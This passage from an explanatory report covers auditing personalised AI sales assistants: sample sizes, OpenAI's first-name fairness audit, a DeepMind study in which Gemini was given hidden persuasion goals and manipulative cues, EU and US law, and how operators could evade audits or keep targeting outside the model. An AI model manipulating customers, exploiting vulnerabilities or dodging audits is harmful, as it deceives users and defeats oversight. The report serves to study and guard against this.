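The auditor should also compare anxious customers with other anxious customers, to see how much answers vary by chance. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, show how large this variation can be. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models questions such as which sales software is best, each time as one of ten kinds of buyer. They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of brands that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.42 to 0.51 when the same kind of buyer asked again, and 0.22 to 0.35 between different kinds of buyer.

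If the researchers had not repeated the questions, they would have attributed all the variation to the buyer. Their comparison is slightly uneven because they built the lists for the same buyer from five runs each and the lists for different buyers from ten. They also had no standard for deciding which differences were warranted. A sole trader, for example, may well need different software from a large company.

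The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of answers per profile, and p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one between p₁ and p₂. To detect a shift from 50% to 55%, the auditor needs about 1,560 answers per profile, or 3,120 in total. The number per profile falls to about 385 for a shift to 60% and rises to about 39,000 for a shift to 51%.

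The formula assumes independent answers. Asking one question 1,560 times would show how the assistant handles that question but reveal little about how it handles others. If an auditor repeats questions, the margin of error should reflect how much the results vary from question to question, which Jack and colleagues did by resampling whole questions. An auditor who tests ten barred facts also needs a stricter threshold, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among the ten tests raises the requirement to about 2,650 answers per profile.

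Finding no significant difference does not prove that the assistant meets the limit. With 1,560 answers per profile, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so an auditor could be confident that the true gap is below five points only if the measured gap is below 1.5 points. An assistant that treated everyone identically would fail this stricter test by chance about 40% of the time, or 20% of the time with about 2,100 answers per profile.

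The audit also needs pairs in which the answers should differ. An assistant that ignored everyone's needs would pass every test of equal treatment, so the auditor should check that deaf customers get plans they can use. Even then, the audit covers only the facts someone thought to test. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit users identified only by their favourite colour, and a test comparing anxious users with others would not have found this.

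### OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT

In a large audit of this kind at OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, 2024) changed only the user's first name. ChatGPT had this name in about 15% of chats at the time. They drew on 1.1 million real requests covering 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or a story, and tested six models. GPT-4o compared the answers for names typical of women and men, and of four racial and ethnic groups.

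Chance differences can look like bias. One user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT took to mean either education or engineering. If it chose each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, then in a quarter of paired answers, the woman would get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse would happen in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case. In the real test, ChatGPT's answers did vary with the name, but the difference disappeared when the request said "some" projects instead of "5". An audit that uses only one wording can therefore miss a difference or exaggerate it.

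In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in every model. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups.

Small differences appeared only across many thousands of answers. GPT-4o rated the answer to the user with the woman's name as simpler in language in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge who read only one of those answers would have no reason to object to it. Similarly, plan A may be a defensible recommendation for each anxious customer, and only a comparison would show that anxious customers get it more often than relaxed customers with the same needs.

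Judges can still be unreliable when they compare two answers. When the researchers told GPT-4o which group had received which answer, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. GPT-4o's ratings then correlated closely with people's ratings for gender (0.86), but weakly for comparisons between Hispanic and white names (0.34). An auditor of the phone assistant should therefore rely most on which plan it recommends, since software can count this, and check judgements of tone against human ratings.

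Stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's standing instructions. An auditor who tests only one of these sources can therefore seriously underestimate the problem.

Eloundou and colleagues found rates 3 to 12 times lower in the final models than in the same models before reinforcement learning, but the treatment gaps that Demir and colleagues measured grew during this kind of training. The two studies used different models, rewards and measures, so a developer cannot assume that reinforcement learning will help or harm, and has to test the finished product.

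A name reveals much less than a full profile. The audit also used only English requests. It used only the first message of each chat, because changing an answer can change what the user writes next. It could not detect bias caused by differences in how people write, or show whether the answers affected anyone's decisions.

### Measuring the effect on people

Researchers have to test a system on people to find out whether it changes their decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people from Britain, the United States and India. This study is separate from the five-day trial described earlier. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

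About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns to the model, which was given a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a risky fund. For half of this group, the model was also told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while for the other half it was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. The researchers measured changes in belief, then asked participants to act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a bonus.

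In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue when it had instructions to use such cues, and 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions on policy. Both were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign petitions. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

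Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attacks on an opposing group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear mainly on people who were already resisting. Still, counting frightening phrases is a poor substitute for measuring what people do. A phone company would need to test which phone plans people actually choose, since the results for one topic did not predict those for another.

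The study cannot show how much a profile adds to manipulation, because no participants talked to a model that had one. The researchers leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. To measure the effect of a profile, they would have to give the model the same hidden goal in two groups and the participant's profile in only one.

Such a trial would have to be large. In the earlier example, a generic pitch persuades 30% of customers and a fitted one persuades 33%. Detecting that difference would take about 3,750 people per group, more than Akbulut and colleagues had in each condition across all three subjects. If the profile affected only a few vulnerable people, the trial would have to recruit enough of them to analyse separately. The trial also could not ethically cause them serious harm, so it could not directly test for the kind of harm that European law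 prohibits.

### What the law requires

A legal duty can forbid a harmful outcome, however the system produces it, or require a design feature or precaution, even if nobody suffers harm. An outcome duty can cover methods that lawmakers did not foresee, but compliance is hard to check in advance. A design duty is easier to check, but a company can satisfy it on paper without giving users much protection.

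The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI mainly by outcome. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
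4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines give the example of a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or vulnerabilities, to the point of causing significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, including when a system learns manipulative techniques from its training data. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

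A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The phone customer's deafness is a disability, and serious debt might count as an economic situation. Her divorce and her deference to experts fit the list less easily, though the ban on manipulative techniques could cover a pitch that exploited them.

Both bans apply only where the harm is significant. A pitch that frightens her into paying a few euros more each month would probably not meet that test, but one that pushes someone already in debt into an unaffordable contract might. The European Commission also advises reading the bans narrowly because the penalties are so high. A company could therefore obey the AI Act and still break the five-point limit in the specification.

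Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. According to Freshfields, a law firm, these are services with over 45 million monthly users. A phone company's own assistant would probably be too small to qualify. Article 27 applies to online platforms more widely. According to DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, they must describe the main factors behind their recommendations and make any settings for changing those factors easy to reach.

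A company can offer the required option and still discourage people from using it. EDRi (2026), a European digital rights network, alleges in a complaint that YouTube makes its option without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to reach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) advises platforms to present the options equally, without nudging users towards profiling, and to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has it turned off. For the phone assistant, an auditor should therefore check how many steps it takes to get an answer that doesn't use stored facts, and whether the software keeps adding to the profile while that option is on.

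Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, applies to companies of any size that decide how to use personal data. It requires them to build safeguards such as data minimisation into their systems. By default, they may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much they collect, how long they keep it and who can access it.

The input clause applies this duty to phone plans. But the GDPR regulates the use of data and does not ban persuasion as such. An assistant that received only the customer's budget and data needs could still push the plan with the highest commission. A company might also define its purpose broadly, as "improving sales conversations", and argue that information about her anxiety is necessary for that purpose, although a regulator could reject that argument.

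The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that complying with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it respects the AI Act's bans. Records from the specification's tests could also serve as evidence, but passing the tests would not guarantee compliance with the bans.

In the United States, several states passed chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026, often in response to harm to children and to people with mental health problems. Loring (2026), in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?*, describes Washington's HB 2225, which the governor signed in March 2026. The law sets transparency and safety requirements, lets individuals sue over violations, and targets "manipulative engagement techniques", including chatbots that mimic romantic relationships with minors. Loring lists similar measures in California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah.

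These laws combine both kinds of duty, but assistants that sell phone plans to adults are far from their main focus. Federal consumer law may be more relevant to such an assistant. Loring notes that a chatbot could face scrutiny under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act if its design misleads users or omits important information about its incentives. An undisclosed commission could be such an omission.

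### When the operator wants the influence

The specification is easy to enforce if the company that runs the assistant wants to comply, but the company may profit from the influence. Loring cites a Bloomberg report in which the retailer Macy's said that shoppers who used its chatbot spent 400% more than others. The figure shows why a company might want such a system to sell more, though it does not establish that the chatbot caused the extra spending, because people who were already keen to buy may have been more likely to use it.

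Osborne Clarke warns that a system told to maximise spending may find patterns linked to vulnerability, such as a gambler's repeated late-night sessions, even if the operator never orders it to exploit anyone.

How many of the limits remain effective depends on what the operator controls. The table assumes that a separate developer supplies the model and wants the limits to work.

| What the operator controls | What still limits steering | How the operator could get round it |
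|---|---|---|
| The instructions in the prompt | The developer's memory filter, training and edits to activations | Tell the model to favour plan A, or put personal facts in the instructions |
| The prompt and the stored memory | The developer's training and edits to activations | Record deference to experts as a preferred style of explanation |
| The model's weights | No technical limit inside the model | Retrain the model to increase sales |

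Someone who controls only a model's prompt can already influence people a good deal. In the DeepMind study, just putting a hidden goal in the instructions led the model to produce some manipulative cues. Removing the reward for sales from training would not stop a model from following such instructions.

The operator can also keep the targeting outside the model. Its own software could identify anxious customers and add "mention surprise bills" to the prompt for those customers alone. The model would never receive the fact that a customer is anxious, so neither a memory filter nor an edit to its activations would stop the targeting. A matched-pair audit would reveal the difference only if it tested the whole product rather than the developer's model alone.

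An operator that holds the model's weights can undo any training and remove any software around the model, so limits on that operator have to come from law, contracts and inspection.

### What outside verification would need

An auditor first needs test accounts that the operator cannot recognise, since an operator that recognises them could give them unusually fair answers. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents act as users. The auditor keeps an agent's behaviour the same and changes only what the platform can see, such as a stated age of 25 or 55. The auditor can then attribute any lasting difference in what the platform shows to the stated age. The method needs no help from the operator, but it cannot reveal what the training rewarded, and the operator may learn to detect the agents.

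Outsiders may also be unable to test the route that matters most. Eloundou and colleagues published the text needed to imitate ChatGPT's standing instructions, but said that outsiders could not perfectly reproduce its memory feature through OpenAI's programming interface. An outside audit that relied on standing instructions would have found stereotypes at only about half the rate that memory produced. The researchers also could not share the real chats for privacy reasons, so nobody else can fully reproduce their results.

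To check the reward clause, an auditor needs the training code, a record of the scores and the commission agreements. With access to the activations, the auditor could also look for differences that do not appear in the answers. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) does this for systems that recommend books, films and games. It changes one fact, such as gender, and measures both the recommendations and the activations. If a phone customer's anxiety changes the activations but not the recommendation, the assistant has not broken the answer clause, but the auditor has reason to test more questions because the difference could affect other answers.

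The auditor also has to know that customers use the system being inspected. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would show whether the operator had changed them, but the operator would also have to prove that its servers run those files. The prompt and the memory software need the same checks, since changing either can change the advice. Each significant update would require a new audit.

Current law gives outsiders only some of this access. According to Freshfields, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give regulators and vetted researchers access to data. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. But a customer who sees only the answers she receives would rarely have evidence for a complaint. Routine inspection of a phone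 company below Article 40's size threshold would therefore require a new legal duty, or a developer that makes inspection a condition of supplying the model. The auditor should also have no stake in the operator's sales income, and someone other than the operator should decide which facts are relevant to a phone plan.
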